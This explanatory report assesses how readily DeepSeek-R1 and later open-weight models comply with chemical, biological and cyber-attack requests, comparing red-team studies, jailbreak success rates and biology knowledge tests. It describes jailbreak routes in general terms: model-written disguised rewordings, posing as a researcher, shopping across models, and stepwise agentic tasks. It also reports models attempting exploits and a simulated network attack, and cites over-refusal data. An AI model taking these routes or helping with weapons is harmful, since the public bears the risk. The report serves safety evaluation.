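In this test, R1 was about as willing to help with cybercrime as an ordinary open model of the time. It failed on 17 of 40 requests, compared with 14 for V3 and 12 for Llama, and differences this small could easily be chance. Only Gemma clearly did better than R1.

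These intervals account only for sampling error, not for mistakes by Llama-Guard. Applying them to real attacks also assumes that HarmBench's requests resemble what real attackers would ask, which nobody has shown.

#### Which rivals?

Marjanović and colleagues did not test o1, GPT-4o or Claude, and none of their three comparison models is one people had in mind when they contrasted R1 with its American rivals. Two of the three, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, are open-weight models with roughly 9 and 8 billion parameters, against R1's 671 billion. The result is still relevant to whether developers are responsible for refusals, because Google's Gemma refused almost everything on the list. The openness of R1's weights therefore doesn't explain why it answered plain requests.

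V3 is the most informative comparison because DeepSeek trained it and R1 from the same base. V3 gave one flagged response to the 28 chemical and biological requests, and R1 gave 13. Later training must account for most of the difference, and at least two explanations are possible. Training for reasoning may have made R1 less likely to refuse, a question Marjanović and colleagues raise but don't claim to answer. Or R1 may have had too little safety training. They call its results "unsurprising" for that reason, although DeepSeek describes a final stage in which it rewarded safe responses to a large set of prompts.

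A third possibility is that R1's longer output gave the classifier more text to flag. The researchers set out to assess both R1's chains of thought and its responses, and say that Llama-Guard scored the responses. If Llama-Guard also read the chains of thought, part of the gap with V3 would come from them, since V3 doesn't write any. DeepSeek found a large effect of this kind when it counted the chain of thought in its own HarmBench test.

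Individual responses can be hard for the classifier to judge. R1 refused a request for step-by-step help with deploying ransomware and warned of the legal consequences. Marjanović and colleagues caution that such a response can include a disclaimer and still reveal how the crime works, which would be hedged compliance. They argue that a model asked for help making a toxic chemical should refuse without giving any chemical detail, even detail presented as educational.

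### Journalists and security companies

In February 2025, Schechner reported in the Wall Street Journal article *DeepSeek offers bioweapon, self-harm information* that R1 was easier to jailbreak than ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and that it could be led to give instructions for modifying bird flu. The article draws on tests by the newspaper and outside experts. Tech Monitor names three groups that tested R1: the security firms CalypsoAI and Kela, and Unit 42, the threat research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, told the Journal that R1 was "more vulnerable to jailbreaking" than other models, as quoted in Mezha's *DeepSeek R1 is more vulnerable to manipulation than other AI models* (2025).

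Schechner also reports that the major AI developers' apps, including DeepSeek's, refuse direct requests to explain how to make weapons of mass destruction, which fits badly with Amodei's description. Both accounts could be true. DeepSeek's app runs the company's filters around the model, so anyone who tested R1 without them would have seen fewer refusals. The questions probably differed too. A direct request for help making such a weapon is the easiest kind to recognise, while an expert's question about one step in a process may contain no alarming words.

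The Journal's test is better evidence that R1 had safeguards that were easy to get round than that rival models would have resisted the same effort. A list of things R1 could be talked into saying doesn't show how often it complied or how hard the reporters tried with each rival.

(DeepSeek did not respond to the newspaper. Late in 2024 it had joined 16 other Chinese companies in a safety commitment with a Chinese government ministry, which included a pledge to test for safety. Clark's complaint that DeepSeek has published no policy requiring such tests is compatible with this, since a pledge to a ministry isn't a published policy.)

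#### Enkrypt AI's 3.5 times

Enkrypt AI reported in its *Red Teaming Report on LLM DeepSeek R1* (2025) that R1 was 3.5 times as vulnerable as o1 and Claude 3 Opus to producing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content, and twice as vulnerable as GPT-4o.

R1 produced the CBRN content in 13% of attacks. Dividing by 3.5 gives about 3.7% for o1 and Claude 3 Opus, roughly nine percentage points below R1, and dividing by 2 gives about 6.5% for GPT-4o. Enkrypt AI nevertheless graded R1's CBRN risk "HIGH", the same grade it gave R1 for bias, where 83% of attacks succeeded.

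Enkrypt AI does not say how many prompts it used, and the ratio means little without that number. Seven successes in 54 attempts against two in 54 would produce 13% and 3.5 times, as would 700 in 5,400 against 200 in 5,400, but the difference could easily be luck only in the smaller test.

The CBRN label is also misleading. Enkrypt AI describes the test as covering graduate-level chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, so it omits radiological and nuclear topics and includes cybersecurity, which is not part of CBRN. The one example Enkrypt AI prints is a question about how mustard gas damages DNA, which R1 answered in detail. The company's press release, *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025), calls this "a clear biosecurity threat". The question is closer to one from a toxicology course, and Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous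 content than other large language models*, a trade-press report on the findings, acknowledges that scientists have known about these interactions for years. Nobody could make a weapon from the answer. If the other successful attacks were similar, the 13% would be very weak evidence that R1 helps with weapons.

Enkrypt AI sells testing and safeguards to companies that use AI, and its report recommends services it offers, including continuous testing, filters and monitoring. As with Anthropic, this commercial interest doesn't make the result wrong, but Enkrypt AI published less information that could be used to check it.

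#### Cisco's chemical and biological prompts

Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania picked 50 of HarmBench's 400 prompts at random. For each prompt, they ran an algorithm that searches for a jailbreak, then used both people and software to check whether it worked. The algorithm found a jailbreak for R1 on every prompt, so its success rate in the chemical and biological category was also 100%.

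That category cannot have contained many prompts. If its share was 14%, as in the academic test, it had about seven. Seven failures out of seven would give a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 100% for the failure rate.

The comparison with rivals is even less certain. One online commenter has said that GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did as badly as R1 on the chemical and biological prompts. Cisco's written account gives no figures by category, so the claim needs caution, but the overall results make it believable for at least one rival. SecurityWeek reports that o1 failed on 26% of all the prompts and the other rivals on between 36% and 96%. With 50 prompts, a 96% failure rate means that the weakest rival resisted only two, so it must have failed on at least five of the chemical and biological prompts if there were seven. o1 failed on 13 prompts in all, which could include every one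 in this category or none. Cisco's 100% figure for R1 therefore doesn't show that it did worse than its rivals in this category.

#### What happens to the gap under a jailbreak

In a further experiment, Marjanović and colleagues gave R1 four examples of known jailbreaks and asked it to write new ones by rewording the 200 HarmBench requests to look harmless. They then tried the new jailbreaks on all four models.

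| Model | Harmful responses to plain requests | Harmful responses with R1's jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 76.0% |

Gemma refused almost every plain request but ended up level with R1 on disguised ones. These figures cover all six categories, not only weapons, and the researchers worry that disguised requests might also deceive safety classifiers, in which case Llama-Guard may have missed some harmful responses. Even so, the large differences in refusal seen with plain requests had almost disappeared. Refusing plain requests therefore doesn't make an open-weight model much harder to misuse for someone who knows how to rephrase them.

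Closed models may resist attacks better. Cisco's 26% attack success rate for o1 suggests that at least one did, although part of that resistance may come from filters outside the model's weights.

### How far the claims agree

The published rates for R1 run from 13% to 100%, mostly because testers counted different things. Cisco counted a prompt as a failure if its algorithm found any jailbreak that worked, which raises the rate because the algorithm gets many tries at each prompt. Anthropic counted every question that the model did not refuse. Marjanović and colleagues asked their questions without disguise and counted the responses that a classifier flagged. Enkrypt AI's 13% is surprising because the company was trying to break R1's safeguards, yet it got a lower rate than Marjanović and colleagues. Its questions, its grader or both must have been very different, but outsiders cannot tell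 which without the prompts.

In the two tests with counts, R1-0528 let through 33 to 37 percentage points more of Anthropic's biological questions than the Claude 4 models did, and R1 gave harmful responses to 39 to 43 percentage points more of the academic chemical and biological requests than the three other open models did. Different people wrote the questions for each test, and the academics had no competing product to sell, so it is reasonable to conclude that, when asked plainly, DeepSeek's early reasoning models answered more of these requests than several rivals did.

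The claim that R1 had "absolutely no blocks" is exaggerated. Rival models did not reliably refuse, since the Claude 4 models answered about half of Anthropic's questions. On cybercrime, the evidence from plain requests does not show a difference between R1 and V3 or Llama.

If compliance counts as a failure in itself, DeepSeek can fairly be criticized for R1's answers to plain chemical and biological requests, which its own V3 mostly refused. The criticism about jailbreaks applies nearly as much to Google's and Meta's open models. Neither of the tests that reported counts included o1 or GPT-4o, so the comparison early headlines invited between R1 and the leading American models of January 2025 on plain weapons questions still rests mainly on Anthropic's statement that R1 "rarely refused".

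## Whether later open models still comply

Some open reasoning models released since R1 refuse most plainly worded requests for help with an attack, whereas R1 often did not refuse them. Resistance to jailbreaks has improved less consistently. In recent tests on agentic tasks, leading open models never refused.

Testers used different questions and graders, so their percentages do not form a single trend. Comparing models within one test is safer than comparing results across tests.

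### Plain requests in 2025

For the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), the FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence tested open and closed models on the same new set of harmful requests. Strong language models wrote the requests in the style of HarmBench, and the team checked, edited and filtered them by hand to get 20 in each of six categories. Developers were unlikely to have trained their models on these requests, whereas HarmBench had been public for more than a year. The team also assembled 96 jailbreak prompts. It graded the answers with StrongREJECT's grader, which is meant to give no credit for refusals or empty replies.

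The table gives the share of requests that ended in compliance for ten of the models, all with reasoning switched on.

| Model | Chemical, biological and drugs (20) | Cybercrime (20) | All six categories (120) | Jailbreak prompts (96) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 40% | 75% | 30.0% | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 55% | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, first version | 50% | 50% | 30.0% | 63.5% |
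| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version | 5% | 20% | 9.2% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5% | 5% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| **Closed** | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 30% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 5% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 55% | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Grok 3 mini | 85% | 75% | 50.0% | 76.0% |

With 20 requests in a category, each request accounts for five percentage points. R1-0528's 40% is eight answers out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 61%. Small differences in the first two columns therefore mean very little.

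DeepSeek's models complied with harmful requests about as often at the end of summer 2025 as at the start. V3.1, which replaced R1 on DeepSeek's own service in August, complied with nine of the 20 chemical and biological requests, compared with eight for R1-0528. It complied with fewer cybercrime requests, 11 compared with 15, but that difference could be chance.

Alibaba's models seem to have changed a lot. The first Qwen3-235B complied with ten of the 20 chemical and biological requests, and the July version complied with one. If both versions were equally likely to comply, a gap that large would occur about 0.3% of the time. The FlagEval team also had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judge whether each answer contained enough detail to help with a harmful activity. By this measure the July version was worse, with enough detail in 29.7% of its answers, against 16.8% of the first version's.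 Qwen3-Next, a later model, scored low on both measures (5.8% and 7.8%), which is firmer evidence that Alibaba improved.

Open models did not always comply more often than closed ones. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b complied with none of the chemical, biological or cyber requests, while xAI's closed Grok 3 mini complied with more of them than any DeepSeek model did. The FlagEval team concludes that open-weight reasoning models "may tend to show more vulnerability", which is fair for the DeepSeek models and the first Qwen3 but not for gpt-oss. Developers can evidently train an open model to refuse plain requests.

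GPT-4.1-mini also graded whether the models' reasoning showed awareness that a request might be controversial. Both R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed this awareness in every case it scored, yet 31.9% of R1's answers and 9.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's were detailed enough to help. Failure to recognize the problem therefore does not explain R1's compliance.

In the academic test from early 2025, R1 answered far more chemical and biological requests than V3, which suggested that training for reasoning might have weakened R1's refusals. The FlagEval results complicate that explanation, because V3-0324, a March 2025 update that does not write a chain of thought, complied with nine of 20 requests, one more than R1-0528. Different graders and questions may explain some of the discrepancy between the two tests. DeepSeek's later training may also have made V3 more compliant even without long reasoning.

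### Plain requests in 2026

Struppek and colleagues reported in May 2026 that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request about CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but complied with 98% to 100% of them after jailbreaks.

An independent safety evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, from April 2026, was less favourable. The model refused far fewer requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did. Open models from different companies, only a few weeks apart, thus differed widely in how readily they complied.

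CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is the most useful for this question because it assessed cyber, biology and agentic work separately. GLM-5.2 complied with a low percentage of the 30 malicious cyber requests. CAISI counted a response as compliant only if a grading model marked it "fully compliant", so a partial answer would not have raised the rate. The sample is also small, so a model that refused all 30 requests could still have a true compliance rate of nearly 10%.

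GLM-5.2 was much less guarded about biology. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI calls the questions sensitive but does not publish them or describe them further, so it is hard to say how bad this is. Its cyber requests state a malicious purpose, but it does not say whether the biological ones do.

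The comparison is also uneven because the American models had their public filters and GLM-5.2 had none, so the results probably make Z.ai's training look worse relative to its American rivals' than it is.

### How CAISI measures detail

A compliant answer can be nearly useless, so CAISI also measured how much relevant information each response contained. A grading model used a rubric for each question to calculate what share of the keywords relevant to that request appeared in the response.

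Suppose the rubric for one request lists 20 terms that a full answer would use. A response with 15 of them scores 75%, and a refusal scores close to zero. The score therefore distinguishes a page of specific instructions from a paragraph of generalities, even though a simple count of compliant responses would include both.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 gave more detail than American models, but this means only that its answers included more about the subject. The rubric used to measure detail doesn't show whether the instructions would work. A bread recipe that mentioned flour, yeast, salt and an oven could get full marks on such a rubric even if it called for a kilogram of salt. The rubric might also undervalue a short, correct answer that used other words.

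### Jailbreaks

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, covered DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the "most secure" of the three, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, and that with public jailbreaks they gave detailed help with tasks such as phishing and malware in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for American models.

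NIST announced these results with a statement from the Secretary of Commerce that "American AI dominates", and the government's AI plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Both are reasons for some caution about the framing, especially since CAISI's jailbreak comparison includes only one Chinese company. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and it is not a gap between open and closed models, because the American group included gpt-oss, which is open.

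The FlagEval team's 39.6% for R1-0528 under jailbreaks and CAISI's 94% measure different things. The team averaged over 96 jailbreak prompts of varying quality, while CAISI used a technique known to work. An attacker can try another wording when one fails, so CAISI's figure is probably closer to what a persistent one could achieve with R1-0528.

GLM-5.2 did better, refusing most of the malicious cyber requests even under the most effective of CAISI's 30 public jailbreaks. Its jailbroken responses were often less detailed than its responses without a jailbreak, in both biology and cyber. CAISI calls the model "moderately robust" to public jailbreaks.

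A jailbreak may make a model less helpful because its elaborate wording distracts the model from the request, so the model plays along with the scenario and says little about the subject. A jailbreak might also set off a refusal that the plain question would not. The FlagEval results are slight evidence that jailbreaks can reduce compliance. V3.1 complied with 25.0% of the jailbreak prompts and 26.7% of the plain ones, although the two sets contained different requests.

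V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken. GLM-5.2 did better against jailbreaks than V4-Pro, though the two were tested only two months apart and came from companies with similar resources. This suggests that open developers can make jailbreaking harder. But CAISI used jailbreaks that were already public, which Z.ai could have trained against, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 would withstand new ones written for it.

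Some closed models also comply when jailbroken. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, wordings that work across many requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike publishers of open weights, xAI and Google can block the jailbreaks once they learn of them.

### Agentic tasks

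The improvement in refusals does not extend to tasks in which the model acts on its own. CAISI took its ten agentic tasks from ExploitBench, a public test developed at Carnegie Mellon University. The model receives a vulnerable version of the software that runs code in the Chrome browser and tries to build an attack on it. CAISI scored safeguards by counting the messages the model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 never refused. With only ten tasks, its true refusal rate could plausibly be as high as about a quarter, but that is still far below its rate on the written requests.

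Moonshot's Kimi K3 behaved in the same way later that month. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI report that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, including an attack on a simulated company network. It was considerably less successful at both than the leading American models. One excuse for GLM-5.2 is that building an exploit for a known flaw is routine research and CAISI's tasks had no malicious framing. That excuse applies less well to Kimi K3's network attack, because moving through a company's network from machine to machine is harder to mistake for routine research. Even so, professional testers do it with permission, and the simulation may have looked like an exercise.

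SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, got a similar result from GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, which cited a TechCrunch report. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. This account is third-hand and doesn't give the number of tasks, so it deserves less weight than CAISI's. It also seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI gave the models tasks to carry out, while CAISI's 30 requests were questions with openly malicious intent.

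Agentic work may get past refusals because it comes in small steps. A model might read a file, run a program, examine an error and try again. None of those steps looks alarming, so a model trained to recognise dangerous messages may not refuse. A developer could train a model to consider where the steps are leading, but this is harder than training it to refuse a question and would stop more legitimate work.

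Refusing exploit work can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that this was overstated because attackers adapt much faster than defenders. He said a ransomware group can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital cannot do. They could both be right about their own examples, since a model that refused all exploit work would not have helped Hugging Face, but a ransomware group can also use a model that refuses none of it.

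Z.ai tried to avoid the problem by staging the release of GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model to find security flaws by practising in controlled environments, then held back the weights for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes these measures as temporary guardrails, in contrast to the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Z.ai published the model's scores on two tests of hacking ability, then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and alter them almost without restriction. The delay gave defenders a head start and gave Z.ai time to train more refusals into the model.

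### When the request comes with an innocent reason

In mid-2026, counter-terrorism specialists ran a pilot benchmark to test how much a user's stated reason affects models' responses. They graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Not all were reasoning models. Each prompt was a single question with no jailbreak or follow-up. The specialists posed each question with an openly harmful aim, with no stated aim, and as a researcher's question, keeping the technical content the same.

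Compliance was 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research.

Two of the 27 models were copies altered to remove their refusals, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If the averages include these two and weight every model equally, they account for about seven percentage points of each average. The other 25 models would then have complied with roughly 11% of the openly harmful requests and 38% of those presented as research. Giving a research reason would therefore have more than tripled compliance, a larger relative increase than in the averages for all 27 models.

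This finding is a problem for tests that use only overtly malicious requests, such as CAISI's 30 cyber questions. Their results are easier to interpret, because the model clearly should refuse, but they cover only the requests that models are most likely to refuse. Someone planning an attack has good reason to pose as a student or a safety officer. Claiming to be a researcher takes no technical skill, and it would be strange to call it a jailbreak, since real researchers say the same thing.

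In the pilot, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with around two thirds of those about operational security and planning. Overall, 57% of responses were full refusals, and the next most common response was hedged compliance, at 15%.

The pilot covered 26 of the 152 types of misuse on the specialists' list, and each model gave only about 90 responses on average, too few to rank similar models with any confidence. Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, had the best results, so open and closed models did not fall into separate groups.

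Whoever runs a model can also change its behaviour through the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested four system prompts on 36 questions about protein design. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Claude models, and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three models, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro. Most of the questions were legitimate, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily a bad actor could get help. It does show that R1's refusal rate depends on the system prompt, which people who run the model themselves can write.

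### Refusing the wrong requests

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests, but nobody would want to use it. Testers also need to include harmless requests to judge whether an open model has learned which requests are dangerous.

Weidener and colleagues put 141 questions, in 47 sets of three, to 19 models, five times each. The questions in a set ask for the same protein-design work and differ only in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or a protein from an organism or toxin under strict legal control. Three other models classified the responses. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the 19 models. A model's refusal rate could be predicted from the company that developed it, but not from the company's country.

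A 95% refusal rate might look like a triumph of caution. But the three kinds of question were equally numerous, so even if every one of the strictest model's few non-refusals was on the harmless version, it must have refused more than 80% of the harmless questions. Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model discriminates with Youden's J, which here can be written as

J = (share of the riskiest questions refused) − (share of harmless questions refused).

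A perfect J score is 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. A model with an overall refusal rate of about 95% cannot score much above 0.16. The best score was 0.787, for xAI's Grok 4.20, which ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. J also has a weakness, because it counts refusing the riskiest questions as correct even though some have legitimate uses. For example, designing a protein that binds to a toxin is a normal way to develop an antidote.

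Weidener and colleagues also found that nine of 18 models sometimes warned about the riskiest questions and then helped, which a yes-or-no count of refusals cannot show. Three models failed to refuse even a separate set of 15 questions that the researchers had written as ones every model should refuse.

*BioTIER*, by Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) at the pandemic-prevention organisation SecureBio, sorts biological requests more carefully. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions by hand. Of these, 249 concern the narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and Marshall and colleagues say models should refuse them for general users. Another 149 are about research with serious potential for misuse, which they would open to verified scientists. Models should answer the remaining 144, some of which sound alarming but ask only for harmless or widely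 known information. The questions vary in tone and directness, so a model that reacts to alarming words will do badly both on questions it should refuse and on questions it should answer.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is an early example of a developer using both the high-risk and the harmless questions. Beam's developer asked each question three times and had three models vote on whether the response was a refusal. It reports much stronger refusal of the high-risk questions than most other models showed, with only a small loss on the harmless ones. These figures come from the developer itself. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no safeguard results when it released GLM-5.2.

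Marshall and colleagues also worry that, because models differ in what they refuse, a person refused by one can ask another, or ask several and combine their answers. They call this "safeguard arbitrage" and want developers to agree on a common minimum. The help such a person can get depends on the most compliant model that is capable enough, not on the industry's average refusal rate. Better refusals in GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro do not change that person's position much, because R1 and the first Qwen3 remain available to anyone who kept a copy.

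## Whether the weapons information is correct and goes beyond public sources

A person who tries one model after another until one complies may still get an answer that is wrong, or one that adds nothing because they could easily have found the same information elsewhere.

Open reasoning models score well on tests of biological knowledge, nearly matching closed models of the same period. They probably beat most specialists on some questions about laboratory problems. There is much less evidence that they give out weapons information beyond what a web search would find, and most of it comes from one pilot study whose grading is hard to assess.

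### How testers check an answer

Language models produce likely text, which isn't always correct. Errors matter more in a procedure than in an essay because one wrong step can ruin the rest. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole procedure has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of being right. If the user can report failures and the model corrects half of its mistakes, each step ends up right 97.5% of the time, and the chance rises to about 60%. A model that can diagnose failures may therefore be more useful than one that only gives instructions.

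Testers cannot responsibly follow weapons instructions to see whether they work. They can ask experts to look for mistakes in the answers, or they can set harmless tasks that need similar skills and try out the answers. For example, OpenAI's closed model o4-mini wrote scripts for a laboratory robot, and in three experiments the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequences.

Experts are slow and expensive, so testers often use another model as the grader. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a model for step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures and had software grade them. The model could provide relevant instructions, but the RAND researchers say the grader's accuracy needs more rigorous study. They had trouble writing rubrics that properly accounted for the order of the steps.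 A grader that only checks whether each step appears would pass a procedure with all the right steps in the wrong order.

Graders can't tell from a correct answer alone whether the model provided information beyond public sources. To find out, testers need to compare the answer with what people can already find, or write questions whose answers aren't online.

### What the knowledge tests measure

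The simplest tests use multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects or the science behind them. They are cheap to run and need no expert grader. However, recognising a correct answer in a list is easier than producing one, and the model may have seen the questions during training.

These tests also go out of date quickly, because a question no longer separates strong models from weak ones once nearly every model answers it correctly. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight biology tests, ten times each, and found that models from April 2025 did much better than those from November 2022.

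Item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together, makes this exact. In its common form, the chance that a model of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. For a given a, the information that a tester gains from the question is proportional to P(1 − P). This is 0.25 when the model has an even chance and about 0.02 when it has a 98% chance, so the easy question is worth about a thirteenth as much. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied item response theory to dual-use biology tests for RAND. They found that many of the tasks are no longer informative. Recent gains are mostly in difficult tasks, which in theory are the ones relevant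 to real-world risk.

#### Troubleshooting questions

The Virology Capabilities Test is harder. Its questions are about laboratory work that has gone wrong, and the test-taker has to choose all the correct statements from a list. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 virologists helped develop the 322 questions, many of which came from niche problems in their own experiments. The answers were meant to be impossible to find online.

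According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. This score is better than it looks, because if a question lists five statements and any combination of them could be correct, a guesser has about a 3% chance of being right.

The leading reasoning model at the time of the test's release outscored 94% of the virologists. SecureBio, which helped to create the test, wrote in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that a year earlier it had not expected to find models surpassing experts. eWeek reports that the test included models from four developers, one of them DeepSeek, and that even GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, outscored most of the virologists. TakeOverBench's score-tracking page *Biological weapons development* lists a score of 48%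 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

The test measures practical virology, not knowledge of weapons. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. In the version that Beam's developer used, 172 of the 279 questions need an image, so a text-only model can attempt only the other 107. Someone with only a photograph of a failed experiment would have to describe it accurately in words before such a model could help.

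SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is more directly related to weapons, because biosecurity experts chose its pathogens for their potential use in weapons. Each expert who took the test answered only the questions in their own field, while models answered every question, so the experts' and models' scores are not strictly comparable.

#### Finding errors and writing long answers

Testers can also give a model a laboratory procedure that contains an error and ask it to find the mistake. Compared with multiple choice, this better measures whether the model could notice a fault in its own instructions, but many procedures are online and the model may have seen the correct version. To avoid this, OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that scientists with doctorates had used themselves and that weren't available online. The scientists wrote out each procedure and described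 what would happen if somebody performed a step wrongly.

Long-answer questions come closest to what an attacker might ask. OpenAI has a set that covers making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release, and a model grades the answers against detailed rubrics. The grades are only as reliable as the rubric and the grader, and an answer that scores well may still not work in a laboratory.

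"Better than experts" means different things in different tests:

| Test | Task | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Choose all the correct statements about a laboratory problem | 22.1%, the average |
| OpenAI's tacit knowledge test | Multiple choice on practical know-how | 80%, using the experts' most common answer to each question |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a procedure and answer briefly | 54%, the 80th percentile |
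| OpenAI's weapons questions | Write a long answer | About 20% |

A model that scores higher than the average expert may still score lower than a good one, and a group's most common answer is usually better than a typical member's. A model could therefore outscore experts on the first test and score below them on the third, even if it were equally good at both.

### How open models score

The most detailed comparison of open models dates from August 2025, when OpenAI was deciding whether to release gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares DeepSeek-R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking with the copy of gpt-oss that OpenAI had altered to do as much harm as possible. It also compares that copy with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse.

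On the long-answer weapons questions, the altered gpt-oss beat the expert baseline, and the differences between it and the other three open models were within the margin of error. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had therefore probably already released models that could write answers at or above the expert level, at least according to the grading model's scores. OpenAI had to work around refusals to get some of these answers.

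The results for practical know-how were similar. On the tacit knowledge test, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as Kimi K2 and one point higher than o3. Answering some of the questions may require tracking down a paper's author or knowing people in the field.

The models did much worse at finding errors in procedures. The altered gpt-oss did slightly better than R1-0528 on ProtocolQA but stayed below the expert baseline, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for this kind of task. On TroubleshootingBench, both the altered and the ordinary gpt-oss did significantly better than the other three open models. R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking may have weaker practical knowledge of procedures that are not on the internet, but OpenAI both wrote the test and trained the model that did best on it.

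SecureBio ran four further tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test without its image questions. On these, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with web browsing. R1-0528 was therefore not far behind a leading closed model, and if GPT-4o could beat most virologists, R1-0528 probably could too. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to be included.

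OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that on most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. OpenAI had a reason to want this result, because it made the release easier to justify. But OpenAI also gave gpt-oss advantages that the other models lacked, including extra training, so the comparison probably understates what R1-0528 or Kimi K2 could do after similar work. This supports OpenAI's case that gpt-oss added little, but it is less reassuring about open models in general.

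OpenAI also checked whether reducing the biology in a model's training text had helped. It had cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss, but the model still performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was similar in general ability and had no such reduction. A modest reduction therefore seems to achieve very little, though this doesn't refute the claim that thorough filtering works.

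#### Later open models

OpenAI judged that o3 and the altered gpt-oss were both below its "High" level in biology, where a model meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. It was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High by then. The conclusion about gpt-oss may not hold for open models released since.

CAISI's July 2026 assessment found that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, five months after ChatGPT Agent. If GLM-5.2 is as good at biology as at other subjects, it has probably passed the level at which OpenAI started treating its models as High. CAISI did not report a test of dual-use biological knowledge that would settle this, but it published general science scores.

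| Model | FrontierScience | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight** | | |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.5% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.5% | 90.4% |
| **Closed** | | |
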